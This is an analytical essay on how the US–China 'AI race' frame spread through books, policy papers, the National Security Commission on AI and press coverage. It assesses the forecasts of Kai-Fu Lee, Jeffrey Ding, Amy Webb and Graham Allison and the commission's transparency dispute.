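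Most of the €109 billion of investment that Macron announced came from abroad, including €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates, according to UnHerd (2025). The computers would also mostly depend on American chips. UnHerd noted the irony of buying sovereignty from an American company whose exports a president could stop with one order. The programme supports Hogarth's claim that governments would treat AI as a strategic asset, but France was inviting foreign money and technology, which is nearly the opposite of protectionism. Because most of the money came from foreign investors rather than the French treasury, the programme was also not the surge of state spending that Hogarth had compared to the Manhattan Project.

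Britain did only part of what Hogarth wanted. Since January 2022, buyers have had to notify the government before taking over many British AI companies. But in 2024 ministers let foreign investors buy two of the start-ups he had named as worth protecting, the chip designer Graphcore and the security company Darktrace. Nobody bought DeepMind back from Google, which merged it with its own AI division in 2023. Clifford wrote the government's AI action plan of January 2025, which proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI to support domestic companies.

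Hogarth entered government in June 2023 as chair of a new taskforce on the most advanced AI, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million to spend. Two months earlier he had written in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, whose staff tested models from mostly American companies for dangerous abilities rather than trying to build a British rival.

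## The idea of two AI superpowers in the books of 2018 and 2019

Ian Hogarth wanted countries such as Britain and South Korea to build up their own AI. Three months after his essay, Kai-Fu Lee published *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order*, in which such countries hardly matter. In this usage, the AI superpowers are the United States and China, whose AI capacity sets them apart from all other states.

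Lee knew both countries' technology industries from the inside, having led Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and then Google China. He also had a financial interest in Chinese AI through Sinovation Ventures, the venture-capital firm he went on to found. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that most of the firm's investments were in AI and that it was "basically investing exclusively in China". Such a firm benefits when other investors believe that Chinese AI companies are about to win. That doesn't make Lee wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain.

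### Two shifts and four inputs

Lee concluded that China would soon match or even overtake the United States in developing and using AI, based on two changes that he thought were under way.

The first was a shift from discovery to implementation. In *The Four Waves of A.I*, an essay adapted from the book, Lee (2018) wrote that the field had seen "only one true breakthrough in 60 years", deep learning. Companies were now applying it to one task after another, much as engineers had applied electricity to lighting, cooking and trains. If the hard science was mostly done, America's lead in scientists would matter less than the ability to turn known methods into products.

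The second shift was from expertise to data. A deep-learning program generally improves as it trains on more examples. Lee argued that once a company had enough computing power and reasonably good engineers, the amount of data decided how accurate its program would be, so a competent team with a lot of data would beat a brilliant team with little.

Lee thought both shifts favoured China because it had data, entrepreneurs, AI scientists and a helpful government. China had more internet users than the United States and Europe combined, and they used their phones to pay for nearly everything. Its AI scientists were mostly capable engineers rather than stars, but Lee thought that would be enough in an age of implementation. Its government spent heavily and accepted some waste to move faster, an approach Lee called "techno-utilitarian".

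The chapters on entrepreneurs are the most original. Lee said that Chinese founders had learned to compete in a market where rivals copied everything, so they protected themselves by building physical businesses that were hard to copy. Dianping began as a restaurant review site, like the American company Yelp, then built its own payment system and hired a large number of delivery riders on scooters. Yelp also tried delivery but left most of it to the restaurants, then went back to reviews.

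Lee divided AI into four "waves", which he thought were happening at the same time, and estimated the United States' and China's shares of their combined strength.

| Wave | Example | US–China balance in 2018 | Lee's forecast for five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Recommending videos or products | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| Business AI | Predicting which borrowers will default | 90–10 | 70–30 |
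| Perception AI | Recognising faces and speech | 40–60 | 20–80 |
| Autonomous AI | Driverless cars and robots | 90–10 | 50–50 |

These percentages were an experienced investor's guesses, and they were more moderate than the book's title suggests. Lee expected China to lead clearly in one field, lead narrowly in another, draw level in a third and stay well behind in business software.

### The part about jobs

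The last third of the book is about work. Lee wrote that as he watched AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, he was less afraid of killer robots than of mass unemployment and the turmoil it could cause. Steam power had broken skilled crafts into simple tasks that unskilled workers could do, but Lee thought information technology mostly made skilled people more productive and the rest less necessary. Software also spreads faster than steam engines, because anyone can copy it instantly. He predicted that within a couple of decades machines would be able to do 40 to 50 percent of American jobs, which would probably raise unemployment by 20 to 25 percentage points.

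The weak part of this forecast is the step from what machines could do to how many people would lose their jobs. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) noted that readers often drew the same inference from a famous academic paper on automation, which had not estimated how many jobs would be lost. According to that paper, the losses would depend on cost, regulation and social resistance, among other things. Lee did allow for some of this, since his unemployment figure is about half his figure for automatable jobs.

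He also expected AI to produce monopolies, because a company with more users collects more data, builds a better product and attracts more users. This would concentrate wealth within countries and between them. The accounting firm PwC had forecast that AI would add nearly $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with 70 percent going to the United States and China.

Lee's remedies had little to do with national rivalry. After surviving cancer, he wrote that people should find meaning in caring for one another, and he proposed that governments pay a stipend to people who cared for others, did community service or studied. He warned that talk of a race encouraged zero-sum thinking. He compared international competition in AI to the early export of steam engines and light bulbs, which benefited both buyers and sellers.

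### How reviewers read the book

Most reviewers wrote about the contest. *Fortune* (2018) summarised the book as an "alarming prospect" in which China would overtake the United States within a decade and smaller countries would have to side with one or the other. *The Economist* said in a headline that China would win the struggle for AI supremacy. A shortened version of its review in the *Star Tribune* called AI "the new space race" and did not mention jobs.

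The forecast also changed from one report to the next. *A tale of two tech giants* (Xing, 2018), in *China Daily*, reported that Lee expected China to have a slight lead in five years. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US* reported that China might move ahead in business AI within as little as two years. That is hard to reconcile with the book, in which Lee expected the United States to keep its largest lead in business AI.

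Some reviewers noticed the ending of Lee's *AI Superpowers*. Judicature reported his wish that people would treat AI as a chance to work together and not as "a race to global conquest". The New York Journal of Books called the book "really two books". Lee was partly responsible for other reviewers missing the ending, because he put the contest in his title and left his warning about it until the final chapter.

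### Does data decide the contest?

Zwetsloot, Toner and Jeffrey Ding replied to Lee's book in November 2018 with *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a review essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Ding had already published his study of China's AI strategy. The three researchers praised Lee's account of Chinese companies and his chapters on jobs, but thought the chapters in between, on which country would win, were the worst part of the book.

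They disputed the claim that discovery was over. Researchers had worked out the basic ideas of deep learning decades earlier, and recent progress had come from many small and medium-sized improvements, together with faster chips and larger datasets. Those improvements were continuing, so laboratories that did fundamental research would keep finding things that companies looking for quick profits would not. Lee himself conceded that the United States was far ahead in such research.

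At a talk in Shanghai that Xing reported, Lee answered that America led in fundamental research by at least ten years, but that the lead mattered little because academics published their results. This was a good point in 2018, when a Chinese company could read about a new method on the day it appeared. It became weaker after 2022, when the leading American companies began to keep their best methods secret.

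Lee's claim about data spread further than anything else in the book, partly because he described China as the "Saudi Arabia" of data. Zwetsloot and colleagues accepted that China had more data but objected to the comparison with oil, because a dataset, unlike a barrel of oil, is mostly useful for questions about the things it records. Records of what Chinese readers click on will help a company predict their next clicks, but it is much less clear how they would help an air force. The reviewers also cited Andrew Ng's view that big data was "overhyped", since many problems never produce large datasets, and reports from inside Tencent that its departments had trouble combining their data.

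Lee partly agreed with them. He told IEEE Spectrum that Google's data from Estonia might not help its work in India, and that rich data about one group of people with the same language and habits could be better. Tencent had such data because the average Chinese internet user spent half their time online in its app, WeChat. This is a sensible reason to expect Tencent to do well in China. But if Estonian data doesn't help in India, Chinese data won't easily help in other countries either, so the argument doesn't support a forecast about world leadership.

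Privacy was another disputed part of the claim. Lee thought Chinese consumers had willingly traded privacy for convenience. The Star Tribune's reviewer replied that these consumers might change their minds as they grew richer. Ding told Vanian that Westerners confused privacy from the government with privacy from companies, and that Chinese consumers cared a good deal about the second. China adopted a strict law on companies' use of personal data in 2021.

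The large language models of the 2020s provide the clearest evidence against Lee on this point. Developers trained them mostly on text from the public internet, much of it in English, which companies in either country could collect. A billion people's payment records were of little use for training them. Computing power turned out to be scarcer than data, but Lee had written as if a company needed only a certain amount of it.

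Zwetsloot and colleagues also thought that Lee overrated the Chinese state. American analysts had cited China's $150 billion semiconductor fund as proof that the state could build strategic industries, but the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014. Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone. China's big science projects had also sometimes moved money from good laboratories to well-connected ones.

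### Ding's AI Potential Index

Ding had tried to measure the two countries' positions in March 2018, six months before Lee's book came out. His AI Potential Index estimates a country's share of the world's AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100. He chose four drivers of AI development and measured each using one or more proxies, expressed as shares of the world total. He averaged the proxies within each driver, then averaged the four driver scores with equal weight.

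| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | AI companies; total investment; funding for start-ups in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
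| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China scored about half as much as the United States and led only in data. Ding used the index to test the argument that data outweighs everything else, which Qi Lu, the chief operating officer of Baidu, was already making. Ding found that data would have to be over four times as important as each of the other drivers for the two countries' scores to be equal. His figures require slightly more than that, about 5.2 times. If the other three drivers each have a weight of 1 and data has a weight of *w*, the scores are equal when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6. Someone could still believe that data matters that much, but it is a strong assumption.

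Ding called the index a first estimate and said that the relative sizes mattered more than the exact numbers. Some of the measures are rough. Counting mobile users probably understates the American position, because it leaves out the data that Google and Facebook collected from people worldwide. Semiconductor production overstates it, because Chinese companies in 2018 could buy American chips. That measure became more relevant after the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022.

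The commercial figures also varied between sources and from year to year. Ding used an estimate that Chinese AI companies had raised $2.6 billion from 2012 to 2016, while another source he cited put Chinese funding at $9.6 billion over an unclear period. Using the second source's figures for both countries raises China's score to about 19 and leaves the American score at 33, so the United States scores higher with either source. Chinese start-ups received 48 percent of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017, up from 11.3 percent the year before. Lee cited the 48 percent as evidence of a historic surge, but a share that rose so much in one year could also fall quickly.

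The index measures a single moment, so China's low score in 2018 could not prove Lee's forecast wrong. It did show that he was predicting a very large change in a short time.

### Amy Webb's nine companies

In March 2019 the American futurist Amy Webb published *The Big Nine*, which divides AI between the United States and China but is mainly about nine companies. Six were American (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple) and three were Chinese (Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent). Webb thought a small and rather uniform group of people at these companies was making decisions that would affect everyone.

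She criticised both groups, for different reasons. The American companies were under pressure from the stock market to release products quickly, which left little time to think about the consequences. The American government had no long-term plan and mostly left them alone. The Chinese companies were also commercial, but they had to serve the long-term aims of the Chinese Communist Party, including surveillance of Chinese citizens.

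The contrast is useful but slightly oversimplified. Alibaba and Tencent had large foreign shareholders, and the Chinese market Lee described was more ruthless than Silicon Valley. But Webb was right that the Chinese state had final authority over these companies. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market launch of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before it was due.

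Webb then told three stories about the next fifty years. In the optimistic one, the American companies cooperate with one another and with democratic governments, put safety ahead of speed and give people control of their own data. In the pragmatic one, they make only minor changes, and people put up with many small harms and become tied to one company's products. In the catastrophic one, China extends its system of control to other countries and finally uses a superintelligent AI to destroy the populations of the United States and its allies.

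Webb meant these scenarios to make readers think about present choices, not as predictions. Even so, the third is much more speculative than her account of the companies. Nothing in China's published plans suggests exterminating anyone, and critics of race language see old Western fears of Asia in such stories. A reader who remembered only that chapter would conclude that the danger came from China, although much of the book is about the failings of American companies.

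Her main proposal was an international body, the Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation, which she suggested placing in Montreal. Member governments would agree on standards for safe AI, and experts from several disciplines would check whether companies' systems met them. This would address a problem that Lee left to goodwill. But it would work only if the Chinese and American governments both let outsiders inspect their countries' companies. Nine governments and the European Union's AI office began a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, but China was not a member.

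Webb's list of nine companies quickly became outdated. It omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and IBM no longer belongs on it. The list was still partly right, since OpenAI and Anthropic depended on money and computing power from three of the nine, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. DeepSeek fits less well, because a Chinese hedge fund paid for it without help from any of the nine.

### From Lee's book to a policy paper

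Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his book on whether America and China are destined for war, brought the idea of two superpowers into policy writing. He and a co-author wrote the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, first published in December 2019, to "sound an alarm". They called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" on course to overtake the United States within a decade, and said this was a race America "can and must win".

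Allison relied on Lee for his account of China's effort and repeated much of his argument, including the comparison with Saudi Arabia. He disclosed that Lee, an investor in Chinese AI, had shown him around Beijing's technology district. But Allison gave President Xi Jinping a larger role than Lee had. He wrote that China's effort began with Xi's "personal reaction" to AlphaGo's defeat of the world Go champion, after which Xi set targets and chose five companies as national champions. Lee's account of the AlphaGo story includes investors, entrepreneurs and officials, but not Xi. Ding reported that the science ministry had named the first four companies.

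Most of Allison's evidence was a list of fields in which China was ahead. Tencent's payment service had 900 million Chinese users, while Apple's had 22 million American users. Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 face-recognition contest. The speech company iFlytek had 700 million users, almost twice as many as Apple's Siri, and the drone maker DJI had 70 percent of the world market. Allison was right that many Americans underestimated these achievements.

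In an interview with Klotz, in *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?*, Ding said such lists suffer from an "AI abstraction problem", in which people pick examples where China might be ahead, such as face recognition, and assume that the lead applies to AI in general. He doubted that being first in face recognition would do much for the rest of an economy. He expected larger gains from things like smart electricity grids and self-driving cars, and thought the United States and Europe led in the technologies behind them. Payment apps are an even weaker example, because Americans already had credit cards.

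Allison was more careful in places than his title suggests. He advised taking raw patent counts with "a grain of salt", and he expected America to keep its lead in business software, advanced chips and quantum computing for a decade. He also made Lee's argument conditional. China had the advantage if the next ten years were an era of implementation, but the United States did if progress came from breakthroughs like deep learning. This states the question better than Lee did, but it conflicts with the alarm at the start of Allison's paper, which assumes an era of implementation.

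### Two of Lee's forecasts, checked

Lee's forecast of a slight Chinese lead by about 2023 was wrong. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese companies spent the following year trying to catch up. When Lee wrote that the age of discovery was over, researchers at Google had already published another breakthrough, the 2017 network design that ChatGPT used.

The gap then shrank a great deal, as the Stanford figures that Abiri cited show, and in January 2025 DeepSeek impressed American engineers with a strong, cheaply trained model. This partly supports Lee's belief in China's engineers. Lee himself has moved closer to his critics. In October 2025 he told a conference in San Francisco that the United States would keep a substantial lead in advanced research and in companies' use of AI, while China would dominate consumer applications and robot manufacturing, according to VentureBeat.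 Ding, who agrees with him about companies' use of AI, told a US Senate committee that China's adoption of cloud computing and industrial software lagged "far behind the US", the South China Morning Post reported.

Lee's forecast that China would draw level in autonomous AI has proved more accurate, though it took longer than five years. Baidu reported in late 2025 that its robotaxis had reached 250,000 fully driverless rides in a week. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, had reported the same number of weekly paid rides that April, but by December one of its investors put the weekly figure at 450,000. Waymo was still ahead on this measure by less than two to one, whereas Lee had put the American advantage in 2018 at nine to one. Ride counts are weak evidence of which cars drive better, and the two services operate in different cities at different prices. Lee's category also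 included drones and robots, and China makes far more of both than the United States does.

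## How the race frame entered US institutions: the National Security Commission on AI

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), whose members spent the next two and a half years drawing up budgets, hiring rules and draft laws for the contest with China. Critics of race language often call this kind of change securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to a state's survival and thereby justifying measures outside normal politics.

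Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They call a warning on its own a "securitizing move". It succeeds when the people whose consent matters accept it so fully that a government could break its ordinary rules, for instance by acting in secret or restricting rights, whether or not it does. A country can securitize a real danger as well as an imaginary one.

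The NSCAI is a case of securitization only if someone presented falling behind in AI as a threat to the survival of the United States, and Congress or the public accepted this claim strongly enough to excuse exceptional measures. Lobbying for a larger research budget would not qualify, even if the lobbyists repeatedly cited China.

### Schmidt's warning

Eric Schmidt, the NSCAI's future chairman, gave his best-known warning in November 2017, at a CNAS conference in Washington. He was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and led a board of outside advisers to the Pentagon. According to CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he summarised China's new AI plan as follows: "By 2020 they will have caught up," by 2025 they would be better than the Americans, and by 2030 they would dominate the industry. His summary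 went further than the plan, whose goal for 2025 covered only some technologies.

Schmidt was describing China's goals, and his own forecast was milder. When an audience member asked for it, he said he expected the American lead to last for the next five years, by which time China might have caught up. But the headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented his summary of China's goals as a prediction. A month later, a commentary on CNAS's website, *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), called the speech a "wake-up call" and claimed China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025, five years before the date in the plan.

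Schmidt also cited Sputnik and the interstate highways (which Congress had funded in 1956, the year before Sputnik) as spurs to national effort in the 1950s, and told his audience, "This is that moment." He said the country could act out of fear or out of a wish to lead, and added, "I don't care how we get there." His requests were fairly ordinary. He asked for more money for basic research, which the Trump administration was proposing to cut, and for visas for foreign scientists, including Iranians.

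Schmidt was less willing to talk about an arms race. When a State Department official asked whether, to prevent one, technology companies would accept limits on what they developed or exported, he replied that China's ambitions worried him but did not necessarily amount to an arms race. He wanted research budgets like those of the Cold War, but he thought regulation would be premature and saw little use yet for arms control. He pointed out that AI has no equivalent of the fissile material that inspectors can track.

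### From a House bill to section 1051

Members of Congress were soon discussing the same rivalry. In January 2018 Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, chaired a House hearing on China's pursuit of emerging technologies. The witnesses included Paul Scharre of CNAS, who had interviewed Schmidt on stage. Transformer cites another Cold War comparison, a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. In September two members of another House subcommittee, the Republican Will Hurd and the Democrat Robin Kelly, published a paper after three hearings on AI. They worried that an authoritarian country such as China or Russia might overtake the United States.

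Stefanik introduced her bill on 20 March 2018. According to ExecutiveGov, she said it was critical to national security and the economy that "the United States becomes the global leader" in developing AI. The *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018) proposed a commission with eleven members and a budget of up to $10 million. The bill had bipartisan support, and Republican Joni Ernst and Democrat Catherine Cortez Masto sponsored a similar bill in the Senate.

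Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the annual defence authorisation act, which President Trump signed on 13 August. Congress asked the members to consider how to advance American AI to meet the country's "national security and defense needs". The first subject on their list was "the competitiveness of the United States in artificial intelligence", including national security, economic security and investment. The second was how to keep a technological advantage. Later subjects included international cooperation, the risks of military AI (such as escalation) and ethics.

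Neither Stefanik's bill nor section 1051 contains the word "race" or names a rival country, but readers still connected the legislation to China. Two weeks after the signing, CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018) described the act as showing awareness of "competition with China".

Congress's decision to create the commission through a defence act probably mattered more than the act's wording, because it made AI a defence subject before the commission had written a report. Only two years earlier, the White House had published its AI reports through a science council. House leaders had sent Stefanik's bill to the committees on science, education, foreign affairs and commerce as well as the Armed Services Committee.

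### The fifteen commissioners

The final law provided for fifteen members instead of eleven. The secretary of defense appointed two and the secretary of commerce one. The senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees appointed the other twelve. These committees covered the armed services, intelligence and commerce in both chambers. Inside Defense reported that Senator Mark Warner made a late change, replacing his first choice, fellow senator Martin Heinrich, with Christopher Darby, who ran an investment fund for the intelligence agencies.

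| Background | Members and their main affiliation in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | Eric Schmidt (Alphabet), Safra Catz (Oracle), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Andrew Jassy (Amazon), Andrew Moore (Google) |
| Investment | Christopher Darby (In-Q-Tel), Gilman Louie (Alsop Louie Partners) |
| Research | Steve Chien (NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory), Kenneth Ford (Institute for Human and Machine Cognition), José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University), William Mark (SRI International), Jason Matheny (CSET) |
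| Former officials | Mignon Clyburn (Federal Communications Commission), Katharina McFarland and Robert Work (both Pentagon) |

The commission began work in March 2019, with Schmidt as chairman and Work, who had championed the Third Offset and Project Maven, as his deputy. Most members knew a great deal about AI or buying weapons. None had a career in arms control or civil liberties, or specialized mainly in China.

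Congress set a May 2019 deadline for an interim report, two months after the commission's launch, according to slides prepared for the commissioners, which NSCAI (2020) later had to release. The commissioners sent Congress a short initial report in July and the interim report in November.

### What the commissioners wrote in 2019

NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) contains a short statement of the race frame: "We are in a strategic competition. AI will be at the center." The commissioners generally preferred "competition" to "race". They agreed on seven principles:

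- global leadership in AI is a national security priority;
- the government urgently needs to adopt AI for defence and security;
- companies and officials share responsibility for the country's security;
- talent matters most, so the United States must train its own experts and attract foreign ones;
- measures against foreign threats must preserve free inquiry and free enterprise;
- ethics and strategic necessity are compatible;
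- American uses of AI must reflect American values, including the rule of law.

The commission called China "our most serious strategic competitor". As evidence, it cited a thirtyfold rise in Chinese research spending between 1991 and 2015, China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Chinese military's growing use of civilian research. It also condemned China's use of face recognition to repress minorities. At home, it complained that federal research spending had fallen to "pre-Sputnik levels" as a share of the economy.

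The chapter on China is more careful than these passages suggest. The commissioners described the two countries' AI industries as deeply entangled, with Chinese researchers working in American laboratories and investors from each country buying stakes in the other's start-ups. They acknowledged theft and espionage, but also reported warnings from universities and companies that separating the two industries would hurt American research and might speed up China's. They counted more than 2,000 AI start-ups in the United States, twice as many as in any other country. Like Kai-Fu Lee's reviewers, they doubted that China's data would help it much outside China.

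The commissioners, several of whom had close ties to the intelligence agencies, wrote that AI "is not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project", which casts doubt on Sam Altman's reported claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". They thought the algorithms were public and that China had openly declared its ambitions. They concentrated on narrow AI because there was no consensus on when a more general kind might arrive.

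The commissioners also wanted diplomacy with rivals. They were considering whether the United States could agree with China and Russia not to let AI authorise nuclear launches, even though compliance would be hard to verify. They also proposed unofficial talks between American and Chinese researchers on AI safety. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping later agreed, in November 2024, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

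The commissioners warned that some countries might lower their standards and use AI before it was ready, and they asked for more research on testing and on defending systems against attack. But they also wrote that "we must not allow technical hurdles to serve as excuses for inaction", and worried that "debate will paralyze AI development". They argued that putting software into service early could improve it, because users would find the faults. That is reasonable for a program that schedules aircraft repairs, but a fault in a program that helps choose targets may harm other people before its users find it.

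### Three official wordings

On 11 February 2019, between the law and the interim report, Trump announced the American AI Initiative in an executive order titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He declared that the United States already led the world and told federal agencies to prioritize AI research, open more of their data to researchers and help train workers. He also wanted to protect American technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations", which he did not name.

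The three texts became more explicit about rivalry. In August 2018 Congress wrote about competitiveness, a term also used in trade policy. In February 2019 the president wrote about leadership, which he said the country already had, and about unnamed competitors. By November the commissioners wrote about a strategic competition with China that the United States could lose within a decade.

The commissioners welcomed Trump's order but pointed out that it provided no additional resources. His administration had asked for $973 million for AI research outside defence in 2020, an increase of less than 2 percent in core research. The commissioners wanted several times as much. They estimated that the National Science Foundation, which funds most academic computer science, would have to double its budget for basic AI research just to support the best proposals it received.

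The language hardened again in March 2020. In a letter to Congress published in NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the commissioners wrote that they had been determined from the beginning to accelerate efforts to "win the AI competition". In November 2019, they had said little about winning and usually used the verbs "sustain" and "preserve".

### Commercial interests

One objection to the commission is that companies were helping to decide how urgently the government should buy what they sold. Four of the fifteen members worked for large technology companies, and a fifth, Schmidt, sat on the board of one. Transformer described the commission as "stacked with industry insiders". Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had competed for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, which Microsoft won ten days before the interim report appeared. In that report, the commissioners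 called for significant investment in cloud computing across the Department of Defense.

When asked in 2017 how technology companies and the military should work together, Schmidt said that he could not suggest Alphabet's products to the military and never would. He added that military purchasing was so different from his industry's that the conflict of interest did not worry him much. Earlier in the same session, he had praised Project Maven, four months before the public learned that Google was working on it. CNBC reported in 2022 that he had invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission, but it found no sign that he had broken any rules.

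Some of the interim report went against the companies' interests. The commissioners complained that industry was hiring AI researchers away from universities, and they favoured export controls on the machines that make advanced chips, which would reduce some American firms' sales. Their call for more military AI also matched what Work had believed since 2014, when he had no product to sell. The members' interests probably limited the range of views on the commission more than they distorted particular recommendations, since people who owed their careers to technology or defence were unlikely to conclude that the Pentagon should buy less technology.

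### Closed meetings and a lawsuit

The public could not easily judge any of this, because the commission met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit group in Washington, said that none of the commission's plenary or working group meetings was open during its first year. EPIC asked for the commission's records, received none it considered adequate, and sued in September 2019.

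EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) relied on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request an agency's existing records. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many advisory bodies to announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public and publish their papers. The government argued that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to the commission. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument on 3 December 2019, a month after the commission's interim report.

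On 1 June 2020 the judge ruled that the second law applied as well. Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) reported that he did so because the members were not federal employees. According to Law & Crime, he saw no reason why Congress could not impose both duties on one body, and called them "Janus-like transparency obligations", after the Roman god who looked backwards and forwards. The commission then held public meetings and released more records. The two sides settled in July 2021, after the commission had published its final report, and EPIC (2021) claimed success.

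Many of the released papers were routine, such as the slides about deadlines. A May 2019 presentation on China's technology industry attracted the most attention. It listed reasons why China was adopting AI faster, including government support for face recognition, and described surveillance as one of the best early customers for AI. Writing in *The Intercept* a year later, Naomi Klein took this as evidence that the commission envied Chinese surveillance.

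The presentation shows how the race frame can make a rival's abuses look like advantages. If the only question is who is ahead, extensive camera surveillance counts as a lead in data. But the slides were background material, not a recommendation, and six months later the commissioners called the same system dystopian. They also acknowledged that more than half of advanced liberal democracies used AI surveillance, so they did not treat the problem as purely Chinese. Because the meetings were closed, it is harder to tell how much the slides influenced the commissioners.

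### What the defenders answered

The commission's defenders could say, first, that Congress needed people who understood the technology. The commissioners noted that AI had reversed the Cold War pattern, in which the government paid for research that companies later used. Most of the expertise was now in companies and universities, so a panel without their employees would have known less. This justifies having several such members, but it doesn't explain why one of them had to be chairman.

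Policy researchers also liked the interim report. CNAS's *Artificial Intel* (2019) called it a milestone toward a national strategy, and CSET praised its call for high-level diplomacy. Neither organization was fully independent of the commission, because Work had run CNAS and Matheny was CSET's director at the time. Still, the report does propose diplomacy, which counts against the idea that the commission existed only to alarm people.

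A commission on national security will sometimes discuss classified material, but the open-meetings law already lets a committee close the sessions that need it. In the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners wrote that two principles had guided their work, "the need for action and the importance of transparency", but they deserve more credit for the first than the second, at least before June 2020.

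### The final report and the test

In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared for the AI era and that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, they asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, more federal research money and tighter controls on exports of chip-making machines. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* reported that they also supported developing autonomous weapons, provided that commanders authorised their use and international law allowed it.

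The commission had a good deal of influence. Its former spokesperson, Tara Rigler, told The Batch that Congress had put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the 2021 defence act, which passed before the final report appeared. She also credited the commission with the State Department's new cyberspace bureau. That claim is weaker, since the commissioners had written in 2019 that the department was already planning one. Matheny moved to the White House in 2021, and *Wired* named him among the people behind the chip controls of October 2022. The Biden administration began those controls alone, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. Starting alone went beyond the advice of his fellow commissioners, who had insisted in 2019 that the United States act with its allies because acting alone would hurt American companies without stopping China. In July 2025 the second Trump administration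 opened its AI Action Plan by stating that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI".

The commission came close to meeting the first part of the definition of securitization, which is presenting an issue as a threat to survival. In 2019 its members wrote that "the future of our national security and economy are at stake", and they argued that losing the military lead could endanger the alliances that had prevented a great-power war for seventy years. They warned about the country's safety and rank but did not quite claim that the United States might not survive.

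Congress accepted the warning only in part. It adopted many of the cheaper proposals, such as testing recruits for computing skills, and was slower with the expensive ones. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, a large increase but well short of fivefold. The commission also remained subject to the ordinary rules despite its warning. It was an advisory body that worked through hearings, budgets and draft legislation, and when it tried to keep its meetings closed, a small non-profit sued and won.

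Buzan and his colleagues observed that in defence the exceptional becomes routine, because armies and intelligence agencies have standing permission to keep secrets and need not declare an emergency each time. This complicates the conclusion above, since an issue that becomes a defence matter may be securitized without any dramatic break. Congress made AI partly a defence matter when it used a defence act to create the commission. But most American AI policy remained outside defence. Companies kept publishing research and selling their products freely, and universities kept admitting Chinese students. On the strict definition, the commission made a securitizing move that only partly succeeded. It did make competition with China the normal official reason for American AI policy, under presidents of both parties.

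## How common the race frame was in the press

The NSCAI brought the race frame into government, but most people who encountered it did so in the news. In the largest counts, the race was the most common of a small set of frames, though fewer than one in ten articles that mentioned AI used it. Writers on AI policy often say that the frame dominated public discussion in these years, which could mean that more articles used it than any other frame, that it appeared in a large share of all articles about AI, or that it had the most influence on decisions. Researchers can test the first two claims by counting articles, but not the third.

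### Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs

In 2020 CSET published a first count, covering English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters, the website Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. Paid annotators read the articles and marked each use of the frame. Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021) used these annotations to train software to find the frame automatically, and published the totals in *RheFrameDetect*. Of 4,088 articles that mentioned AI, 293 (about 7 percent) used the frame. Of those, 249 were from Reuters, 43 from Defense One and one from *Foreign Affairs*.

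Two annotators independently marked a tenth of the documents to check for consistency. They agreed on 97 percent of articles and 87 percent of paragraphs. The 97 percent figure is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because two people who rarely see a frame will agree about most articles even if they read carelessly.

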